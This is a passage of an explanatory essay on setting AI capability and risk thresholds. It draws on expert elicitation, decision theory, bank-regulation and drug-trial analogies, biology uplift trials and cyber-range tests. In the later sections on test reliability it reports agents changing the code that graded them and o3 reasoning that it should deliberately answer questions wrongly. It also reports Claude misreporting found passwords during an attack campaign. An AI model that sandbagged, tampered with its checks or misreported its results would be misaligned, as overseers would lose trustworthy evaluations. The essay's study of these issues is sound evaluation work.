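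In the last step, a computer combines the experts' answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a yearly damage figure. Repeating this many times produces a distribution, which supports claims such as "if a model scores above X, we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion". The modellers link the parameters in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of connected probabilities that they can update when new evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks to work out what moving from qualitative to quantitative thresholds would require.

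Invented numbers show how such results produce a threshold. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most $150 million a year in damage added by AI, and the estimates come out like this:

| Hardest task the model solves | Groups | Attempts per group per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly damage | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 100 | 20 | 5% | $1 million | $100 million | – |
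| Easy | 100 | 22 | 5.5% | $1 million | $121 million | $21 million |
| Medium | 110 | 25 | 7% | $1 million | $193 million | $93 million |
| Hard | 120 | 30 | 10% | $1 million | $360 million | $260 million |

The threshold is the hard task. Once a developer's model solves it, the developer needs protections that remove at least 42% of the added damage, enough to reduce that damage from $260 million to $150 million. A cautious developer would add a buffer and act earlier.

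A tolerance covers far more than one kind of ransomware attack, so the modellers have to decide how much of the total risk each scenario represents and give it a share of the tolerance. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had to narrow their scenarios to make them estimable, so they cannot yet estimate total risk.

Campos and colleagues suggest that experts could also start from a level of risk and work back to a task. For example, they could say which hacking task a model must be able to do before it raises a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A benchmark made of such tasks would be tied to real-world risk from the start, and the experts' answers would also set the threshold.

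*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice allows risk estimates to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A matrix entry such as "unlikely, high impact" can therefore be enough.

### How much do the experts disagree?

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on a single step of an attack. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of creating working malware. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench. If nothing else in the attack changed, the rise from 25% to 40–65% would increase the expected damage by 60–160%.

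Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misunderstood the task. Even with this small panel, the researchers reported a "large divergence in opinion."

For the full ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten parameters with five tasks for each. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable models, which a threshold is meant to catch. The greater disagreement about quantities may be partly an artefact, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit.

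The experts' reasons explain some of the spread. On the number of attackers, some argued that AI would not create many new ransomware groups because the main obstacle is reputation. The ransomware gang LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download. On ransom payments, the experts disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating. More tests of hacking ability would not settle either dispute.

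The experts' stated confidence was also not a reliable guide to whom to believe. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert estimated a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

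Human panels are slow and expensive, so the researchers estimated the other eight scenarios by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the parameters are multiplied together, two that are each 70% lower are enough to produce an elevenfold gap. The human and simulated estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

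A tenfold difference in the added damage would make the threshold in the table useless. If the damage were ten times larger, a model that solved only the easy task would add $210 million and exceed the tolerance. If it were ten times smaller, even a model that solved the hard task would add only $26 million, so no test result would trigger action.

The threshold also depends on whether the regulator compares the mean or the median estimate with the tolerance. In the human estimates, a few very high values pulled the mean above the middle half of the results, so a regulator who uses the mean will set a lower threshold than one who uses the median, even with the same experts. The mean suits a tolerance for expected damage, but it depends most heavily on the extreme cases, which people are worst at estimating. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts,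 likewise found that they disagreed most about severity in the tails.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which attacks gain most from AI, and help experts find exactly where they disagree. The evidence supports these modest claims better than it supports any particular threshold.

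### Putting company thresholds into dollars

Developers mostly chose their current thresholds in a less systematic way. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) call the process ad hoc, with limited justification. They try to restate the companies' thresholds in terms of expected harm so that outsiders can compare them.

Their risk model resembles SaferAI's but adds a multiplier for how the developer releases the AI model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights. As an invented example, suppose an AI model would add $10 billion a year in cyber damage with public access. A multiplier of 0.1 for vetted customers would lower that to $1 billion, and a multiplier of 3 for open weights would raise it to $30 billion. Because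 the damage depends on how the model is released, one test score cannot be the right threshold for every kind of release.

The estimate also depends on how much damage cybercrime already does. Anterola and colleagues start from $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. If AI increased the damage by 1%, that would add $5 billion to the $500 billion estimate, or $166 million to the FBI total.

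The researchers guessed all the parameter values in their cyber model and label them as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. The method can at least identify what evidence is missing, but it cannot yet quantify the developers' biological thresholds, which trigger some of their strictest protections.

### When is a response worth its cost?

A risk tolerance limits the harm without considering what it costs to prevent. Decision theory offers a rule that weighs the two. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, meaning that it will cause a loss *L* if nobody responds. A response costs *C* whether or not the model is dangerous, and it prevents a share *e* of the loss. Without a response, the expected cost is

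*pL*

and with a response, it is

*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

The second is smaller than the first when *C* is less than *peL*. So the developer should respond when

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

If a response costs 1 unit and prevents 80% of a 50-unit loss, the cut-off is 1 / (0.8 × 50), or 2.5%. A developer should respond even to a model that is very probably harmless, because the loss is so much larger than the cost of the response. If the response prevented only 20% of the loss, the cut-off would rise to 10%, because a less effective response is worthwhile only when the danger is more likely.

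The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the damage and ignored the rest would use *L* = 5 and wait until the probability of danger reached 25%. This is one reason to have someone other than the developer set the tolerance. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratically legitimate process, as aviation authorities do for aircraft.

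A test helps by changing the estimate of *p*. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous, so *p* is 5% before testing. The test detects 80% of the dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of the harmless ones, so it raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A model that sets off the alarm has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30%. Of the 865 models that do not set it off, ten are dangerous, or about 1.2%. Since 30% is above the 2.5% cut-off and 1.2% is below it, the developer can follow the test.

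Now suppose the test detects only 40% of the dangerous models, perhaps because the testers put less effort into elicitation.

| Per 1,000 models | Test detects 80% | Test detects 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that set off the alarm | 40 | 20 |
| Harmless models that set off the alarm | 95 | 95 |
| Dangerous models that the test misses | 10 | 30 |
| Probability of danger after an alarm | 30% | 17% |
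| Probability of danger without an alarm | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Total cost if the developer responds only to alarms | 1,035 | 1,815 |
| Total cost if the developer responds to every model | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Because 3.4% is above the cut-off, a response is now justified whether or not the test raises an alarm. The developer would do better to protect every model and ignore the test. With these numbers, this is true whenever the detection rate is below about 56%.

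Developers and their customers are more likely to notice false alarms than misses, but the detection rate determines whether a good result is informative. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of poor elicitation or sandbagging would outweigh every other parameter if they added it to their models.

The developer can use the same arithmetic to set the threshold on the test score. In this example, the developer should respond to any score that is at least about half as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones. Most models with such a score would be harmless, so a threshold set at the score where a model becomes more likely than not to be dangerous would be far too high.

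The rule simplifies the real decision by treating danger as yes-or-no and assuming that a delayed product and a mass-casualty attack can be measured in the same units. It also needs a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, which can be measured only from cases where the outcome is known.

### A threshold set from past crises

Banking regulators have such cases. In a boom, banks tend to lend too much, and when the boom ends, their losses can cause a crisis. Basel III, the international agreement on bank regulation that followed the 2008 crisis, therefore lets national authorities require a *countercyclical capital buffer*, which is extra capital that banks hold in good times and can draw on in bad ones.

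The main indicator for it is the *credit-to-GDP gap*. Statisticians divide the total borrowing of a country's households and businesses by its GDP, then subtract the ratio's long-term trend. If borrowing stands at 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points. Under the guide that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 2010, the extra capital starts at a gap of 2 points and reaches its maximum, 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. Between the two, it rises in a straight line:

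extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points gives 1.25%, so a bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion in capital. Because the response grows with the indicator, a small error in the gap changes the requirement only slightly. A developer's capability threshold, by contrast, usually divides models into those that need the protections and those that don't.

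The Committee chose the two limits by looking at past banking crises. It wanted the lower limit to be high enough that banks would need no extra capital in normal times, but low enough for the indicator to cross it two or three years before a crisis, because banks need time to raise the capital. It wanted the upper limit to be low enough for the buffer to be full before a major crisis began.

Mathias Drehmann, Claudio Borio and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, described the underlying tests in *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (2011). They compared several indicators across 36 countries. For each possible threshold, they counted how often the indicator had crossed it within three years before a crisis and how often it had crossed it when no crisis followed. They then looked for thresholds that caught at least two-thirds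 of the crises with as few false alarms as possible. These are the same two rates as in the worked example, but the economists could count them from past data. The credit-to-GDP gap performed best as a warning that risk was building up.

Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, then economists at the US Federal Reserve, objected in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011) that a regulator has to estimate the trend without later data, which can change the estimate a great deal. They found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from changes in the estimated trend, and little from corrections to the credit and GDP data. A regulator might measure a gap of 6 points, demand the extra capital, and learn years later that the gap had been close to zero. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that such errors could reduce lending by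 a large amount but would raise interest rates on loans only modestly.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis replied for the BIS in *The Credit-to-GDP Gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (2014) that regulators never have the later data, so they need an indicator that gives good warnings with the information available at the time. A measure can predict trouble well even if it estimates the "true" gap poorly. The historical tests had estimated the trend at each date using only data up to that date, and the gap had still predicted crises well.

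That answers the objection about prediction, but it does not make false alarms any less harmful. The record is also weaker than it looks from the number of countries, because many of the crises happened together in 2007 and 2008. The Basel Committee treats the formula as a starting point and expects national authorities to use judgement. Still, both sides could use what happened after the indicator rose as evidence.

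### Setting thresholds without a record

Nobody can run that test on an AI indicator, because there is no series of AI-enabled catastrophes to compare it with. The lack of catastrophes so far is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 20% a year, three years without one would still be slightly more likely than not. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout.

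The AI indicators also have too short a history. Economists can calculate the credit ratio for many countries over several decades, but an AI benchmark may be useful for only a year or two before models outgrow it. Changes in cybercrime are also hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability, because defenders adapt and, as Murray and colleagues note, models and attacks change at the same time.

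Because AI lacks the historical outcomes from which a bank regulator would calculate probabilities, experts estimate them and give their reasons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses structured expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear plants. But few people know both AI and the field in which it might do harm, and their estimates are hard to check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge. It adds that when groups of experts disagree, even the human baseline is uncertain. Using language models to simulate experts does not remove this problem. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that the models come close to the accuracy of human crowds when forecasting events whose outcomes are now known, but that is a different task from estimating the risk of disasters that have never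 occurred.

Some of the estimates behind a threshold can be checked before any catastrophe, which isn't possible if the threshold is defined only by the word "significant". Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions of how much AI will help people in uplift trials, then compare them with the results. Their ransomware model also implies that once AI models can solve nearly all of BountyBench, attacks per group will rise enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. If AI models reached that level and no such rise followed, the estimates would need revision.

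Rough estimates may be enough for some decisions, because the rule depends only on whether the probability of danger is above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 2.5% and a panel's estimates range from 5% to 50%, every estimate supports responding, despite the tenfold spread. If the estimates range from 0.5% to 5%, they fall on both sides of the cut-off and give no clear answer. Further research is most useful in this second case. Until it arrives, the choice depends on whose estimate the developer or regulator decides to trust.

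## How well does a test score track real-world danger?

A threshold on a test score works only if models that score higher are more dangerous. Medical researchers have long had a similar problem. Finding out whether a drug prevents deaths can mean following thousands of patients for years, so researchers often replace the outcome patients care about with a measurement that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Statisticians call this substitute a *surrogate endpoint*.

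### Drugs that improved the indicator and killed patients

Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, proposed a criterion for valid surrogates in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, doctors should be able to conclude that it has no effect on the real outcome, and if it does affect the surrogate, they should be able to conclude that it affects the outcome too. This requires more than a correlation between the two. Write *T* for the true outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment. The most demanding condition is

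P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

Once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should not change their prediction of the outcome. The treatment has to affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case where this condition failed. Heart-attack survivors who have many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave such patients drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting to save lives. The CAST researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. They then assigned them randomly to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo.

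Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. The extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, yet the drugs more than doubled the death rate, evidently because they affected the heart in ways that a count of extra beats did not capture.

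For an AI test, *S* is the score, *T* is the harm, and *Z* is the change from an older model to a newer one. Prentice's condition is unlikely to hold here, because it would mean that any two models with the same score are equally dangerous. One of them may still be better at explaining things to a beginner, reading photographs of an experiment or operating software.

The CAST researchers discovered the problem by counting deaths, but AI developers cannot wait for deaths to occur. They can instead measure something closer to the harm than a test score, such as whether people with a model's help succeed at safe laboratory work. This is still a surrogate, but linking it to the harm requires fewer assumptions.

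### What novices managed in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A METR staff member helped run a trial in summer 2025 to find out what such scores meant in practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the trial's results. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

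Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks resembled *reverse genetics*, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (*molecular cloning*), and using cells to produce a virus that does not cause disease.

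Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

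After seeing these results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made people anywhere from somewhat less successful to more than twice as successful.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

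The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before anyone knew them. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares these predictions with the outcome. The table gives the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks and the rates the trial's planners had assumed. The last column divides the rate with AI by the rate without it.

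| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists overestimated the success rates most, although the ratio between their two medians was closest to the pooled estimate of 1.4. These errors matter because Murray and colleagues' method for setting thresholds depends on expert estimates of this kind. In this first large check, the typical forecaster wrongly expected AI to more than double the success rate.

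### Did the score mislead, or did the trial?

Hong and colleagues give reasons why written test scores might overstate the danger. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert can often recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, while a novice may do neither. Written tests also leave out much of the *tacit knowledge* of laboratory work, the skills people learn mainly by practice, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

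The gap between results on computer-based tasks and in the laboratory appears elsewhere too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. This ratio is far higher than the 1.4 in the laboratory, although the studies differed in other ways besides setting.

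The opposite view is that the trial was too small, and its models too old, to be reassuring. Its planners had expected many more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%. Karnofsky's example of a dangerous level was a 10% chance that a novice succeeds, so the trial could not rule out that level even on these safe tasks. The real task would be harder in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. But Karnofsky's novice has six months, while the participants had eight weeks.

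The trial was large enough to show that a fivefold effect on these tasks is unlikely for the models of mid-2025, though a doubling remains possible. Both the pooled estimate and the main comparison in the trial have an upper limit of about 2.6. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would worry them, giving a fivefold increase as an example.

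A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), changed the explanation for why people failed. It used the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to examine the cloning task, in which people had to choose the right DNA pieces and a suitable method before assembling anything. Making this choice requires carefully comparing sequences on a computer, which takes no manual skill.

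The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces. Only 12 of them completed the task, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempts. Dividing the 12 successes by 29 instead of 56 raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%. The higher rate may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

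Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also cope better with badly written questions. So part of the obstacle was a weakness in the models that developers have since reduced. The written tests had also overstated how useful the models were away from the lab bench, as well as at it. Models that outscored virologists on written questions gave novices wrong answers to a problem that could be solved entirely on a computer.

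The remaining barrier, hands-on lab skill, may be weaker than people assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and it warns against relying on people's inexperience for security. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the planners had thought would be difficult. But far fewer managed cloning or producing the virus.

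People with experience may also get much more out of a model than novices do. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio to have GPT-5 improve a cloning procedure over several rounds of experiments, and the final version was 79 times as efficient as the original. The experiment had no comparison group working without AI, so it does not measure uplift. It does show that a model can be useful to competent people in a laboratory, which the novice trial could not have shown.

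On balance, the written test scores overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a novice in a laboratory. That conclusion does not carry over to the models of late 2026, because nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with them. A developer that cites the 2025 result to relax its biology threshold is therefore relying on evidence about models it has since replaced.

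### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Even a perfect laboratory trial would not show how likely someone who can make a virus is to cause an epidemic. Parry and colleagues also had their forecasters estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. "Human-caused" included both accidents and attacks.

The forecasters' median estimate of the danger was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results. Most of the 65 who answered again afterwards had been wrong about the trial by a wide margin, but their estimates changed only slightly: 26 lowered theirs, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

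The institute also asked what they would think if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with AI. A fivefold rise in laboratory success therefore only about doubled the estimated danger, which is plausible because laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker needs, and AI does not affect accidents and attacks by experts in the same way.

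A doubling can still justify expensive protections. An extra 0.4 percentage points of probability, multiplied by $1 trillion, adds $4 billion to the expected loss for that year. By the decision rule in the previous section, protections that removed half the added risk would be worth up to $2 billion.

These forecasts are judgements about events that have not happened, and they differed widely at first. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the probability at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their estimates were much closer together in the second survey, after they had seen the results and one another's answers. They may have converged because they had better information, but they may also have moved towards the group.

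### Practice networks and real intrusions

Cyberattacks allow a closer test, because researchers can safely attack a realistic mock computer network, called a *cyber range*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one that resembles a company's network and divided the attack on it into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over.

The institute's Folkerts, Payne and colleagues reported early results in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Each model could use up to 10 million tokens and worked without human help. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run in the study reached step 22. In April, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

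A cyber range can test whether a model can connect many different steps without losing track of the task, which a set of hacking puzzles cannot. But AISI's range omitted important obstacles. It had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that takes over the test network might be caught early in a well-guarded one, so the score could overstate the danger.

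A test score could also understate real-world danger, because attackers can help the model instead of leaving it to work alone. Anthropic's *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes a group, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, that used Claude against about thirty organisations in September 2025 and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at a few important decisions.

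The models available at the time would have completed fewer than ten of the range's 32 steps on average within the same token budget. A developer whose threshold was a complete attack without human help would have judged them well below it. Yet one of those models was useful in real break-ins when skilled people directed the work and used ordinary hacking software. Critics saw this weakness in OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity.

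The campaign also showed that a model can be less useful than its activity suggests. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims.

Evidence from real attacks is also incomplete. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its account, and a company can report only the misuse it detects. Nobody knows how many groups tried something similar and gave up, so researchers cannot calculate how often AI-assisted attacks succeed or compare that rate with range scores. For attacks on real organisations, they have only a collection of cases, whereas in biology they have a controlled comparison of people with and without AI.

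### What a pass or fail leaves out

A test score can be a poor guide to real-world danger partly because it may not accurately measure performance even on the test itself. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for *agents*, models that take actions with software tools. Most agent tests record only whether the agent passed, but a log also contains the instructions, every action the agent took and how the grader treated the answer.

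Logs contain cases of agents succeeding without the ability the test was supposed to measure. On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Murray and colleagues used as an indicator, some agents found the answers in write-ups posted online. Looking up answers would not help an agent attack a company whose weaknesses nobody has described. Other agents have changed the code that graded them.

Researchers reading logs have also found errors that make scores too low, which can hide a dangerous model. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, raised performance on one cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing software packages. AISI staff found that a test had counted it as a failure when the model sometimes declined to attack or quietly stopped trying, even though it might have succeeded for a user who got around its refusals. In one safety test, o3 reasoned that it should deliberately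 answer physics questions wrongly, because it would be penalised for doing too well.

A test score can also depend on how many tokens the agent is allowed to use. Kirgis and colleagues cite AISI's finding that performance on cyber tasks kept rising as agents used more tokens, up to 50 million. Testers who stop an agent earlier to save money may therefore underestimate what it could do for a determined attacker willing to pay for more.

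Kirgis and colleagues studied how much faulty tasks can distort a score, using a harmless benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks to be faulty. In some, the official answer broke the airline's own rules, and in others the instructions were ambiguous or the database contained mistakes. When they removed these tasks, the share of tasks that models completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models. If a test for a dangerous ability had a threshold of 30%, the same correction would move the average model from below it to above it.

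Removing 25 of the 50 tasks nearly doubled the average score, from 20.8% to 40%, because the models had consistently completed almost none of the removed tasks (20.8% of 50 is 10.4 tasks, and 40% of 25 is 10). The conclusion therefore depends on whether those tasks were faulty or merely hard. A separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 removed. The two teams of careful reviewers mostly agreed, but they differed on nine tasks. Two language models that Kirgis and colleagues used as reviewers flagged more tasks, 35 and 33.

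The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked about equally capable, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules about four times as often. Prentice's condition fails here because two models with about the same score would behave quite differently in use.

Rodriguez and colleagues did much the same thing with the novices' notebooks, which was useful because a record of who had passed could not show whether failures came from bad advice or poor manual skill. A developer needs to know which it was, because a better model can fix bad advice within months.

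Reading logs takes time, and developers have more reason to do it for some tests than for others. A developer's staff will look for an error that lowers a model's score on a coding test, because it loses the developer sales, but they have less reason to look for one that lowers the score on a weapons test, because a lower score makes release easier. This is a reason to let outside testers see the logs from dangerous-capability tests, with the most sensitive material removed.

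### Checking a safe task against other safe tasks

Better records make a score more accurate, but the test may still use the wrong task. One response is to make tests more like the real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. Older benchmarks often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which are easier to read. The new tasks look more realistic, but so did the troubleshooting questions on which o3 beat the virologists.

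Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test whether a safe task can stand in for a dangerous one. Since nobody may run the dangerous task, researchers would first find out whether results on one safe task predict results on another. They would describe each task with 18 numbers, covering such things as its complexity, how long it takes, and how much biology or programming it requires, and use a formula to turn two tasks' numbers into a similarity score. For many pairs of safe tasks, they would then measure how much AI helps people on each task and check how well the uplift on one predicts the uplift on the other. If prediction works for pairs above a certain similarity, a safe task at least that similar to the dangerous one would count as a reasonable proxy.

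In their worked example, the proxy is designing a procedure for making a harmless protein, and the dangerous task is planning how to acquire materials that could serve a weapon. The similarity is 0.78, and they convert it into a probability that the proxy is valid:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × 0.78)) ≈ 0.88

The researchers made up the values 0.75 and 1.59 as an illustration. These values are not very sensible, because they give a pair of tasks with zero similarity a 68% chance of being valid. Real values would have to come from experiments that nobody has done yet.

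The standard for "valid" is also low, and it varies within the paper. The main text suggests that the proxy should account for more than 25% of the variation in uplift on the other task, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The appendix sets the threshold at a correlation of only 0.25, which accounts for about 6%. A proxy that leaves 94% of the variation unexplained could help set research priorities, but it is too weak a basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

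Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it. The ratio makes very different tasks comparable, but it is unstable when few people succeed without AI. In the novice trial, five people without AI completed the core tasks. If two of them had failed, the ratio would have been 1.3 instead of 0.8, which would have suggested that AI helped. The ratio also doesn't show how many people succeed. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold increase, but raising it from 10% to 50%, a fivefold increase, would create far more capable people.

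Earlier uplift studies were mostly smaller and shorter than the novice trial. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks, several of which do not report how many people took part. Anthropic twice measured how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons, and found an uplift ratio of 2.1 in one study and 1.5 in the other. If the threshold had been a doubling, the model would have crossed it in only one of the studies.

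The resemblance method also has a limit that more data would not fix. Researchers can check predictions from one safe task to another, but the last prediction, from a safe task to a dangerous one, always goes beyond what they have tested. A weapon-making task may differ from all the safe ones in a way the 18 numbers do not cover, such as the need to work in secret. Similarly, the CAST doctors' indicator predicted deaths reliably until they used it in a situation where nobody had checked it.

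Large trials take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores alone. Researchers would run another human trial when the prediction passed a threshold. METR has a similar plan, in which trials about twice a year would show how far developers can rely on quick tests in between. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives as the cost of one leading biology benchmark, and METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money.

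Very little data exists for predicting laboratory uplift from benchmark scores. Participants in the novice trial could switch freely between models from three companies, so the trial gives one estimate for the whole group and none for any single model. Fitting even a straight line from scores to uplift would take at least one more trial, with models that score differently, and several more to test whether the relationship is linear.

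## Can a few indicators stand in for what nobody measures?

Even a test that tracks one danger well covers only that danger. Developers leave many capabilities untested and have to judge them from the ones they test. Karnofsky relied on this inference when he left some capabilities off his list because another capability seemed a good early warning for them. The best argument for this inference is that AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others.

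### Scores that rise together

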